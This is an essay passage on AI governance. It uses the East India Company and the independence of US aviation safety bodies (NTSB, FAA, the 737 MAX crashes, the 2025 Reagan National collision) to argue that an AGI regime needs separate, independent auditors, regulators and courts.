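An AGI company under contract to a government could end up in a position similar to the East India Company's without conquering a territory like Bengal. It could run surveillance or weapons for officials who wanted deniability, while its owners collected a guaranteed profit. It might also have no soldiers who could rebel, as the East India Company's Indian soldiers eventually did.

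### When the checkers stay separate

American aviation combines public and private checks. Private airlines fly planes that private companies build, the FAA certifies the planes and pilots, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes. Families can sue the airline, the manufacturer or the government. Crashes are also easy to count, because nobody can hide an airliner crash for long.

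In 1996 two crashes, of a ValuJet plane in Florida and a TWA jumbo jet off Long Island, killed 340 people. From February 2009 to January 2025, no crash of a large or regional American airliner killed more than one passenger, in well over 100 million flights. Better engines, simulators and warning systems explain much of the improvement. But independent investigators decided which faults the industry had to learn from, and the industry's own failures suggest that the investigators' independence mattered.

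Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1975 because an investigator may have to blame the department's own agencies. The FAA still had to promote air travel as well as make it safe, and Congress largely removed the promotional duty after the ValuJet crash. Congress had also split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors.

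The worst recent failure happened where the regulator and the company shared some of their work. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and Boeing played down a new flight-control system that could push the plane's nose down. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did. Their regulators were useful partly because they had no stake in Boeing.

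The long run without a major crash ended on 29 January 2025, when an army helicopter hit an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington and killed 67 people. Here the government was both operator and regulator, since the army flew the helicopter and the FAA ran the airspace. The NTSB found more than 15,000 occasions in the FAA's own data, over about three years, when helicopters and airliners near the airport had come dangerously close. It blamed the FAA for putting a helicopter route so near a runway's approach path. The government admitted it was partly at fault in a lawsuit by a victim's family.

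An independent agency criticised the government that funded it, and a court case got the government to accept responsibility. A good mixed arrangement for AGI would have to achieve the same. It would need a company that didn't own its auditor, an auditor that didn't work for the president, a regulator that didn't profit from the product, and judges who could hear from all of them. The president can weaken these checks even in aviation, as when Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

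Aviation's record would be harder to repeat with AGI. Airlines lose customers when planes crash, so they want much the same thing as the regulator, but a holder who used AGI to keep power would gain from the abuse, and there would be no wreckage to investigate. Amodei's regulator would also need wider authority than the FAA, its model, which doesn't certify military aircraft. The army helicopter that night wasn't broadcasting its position through a system airliners have to use, because the rules let some military flights switch it off. If the military were similarly exempt from AI regulation, the regulator wouldn't review the Pentagon's models.
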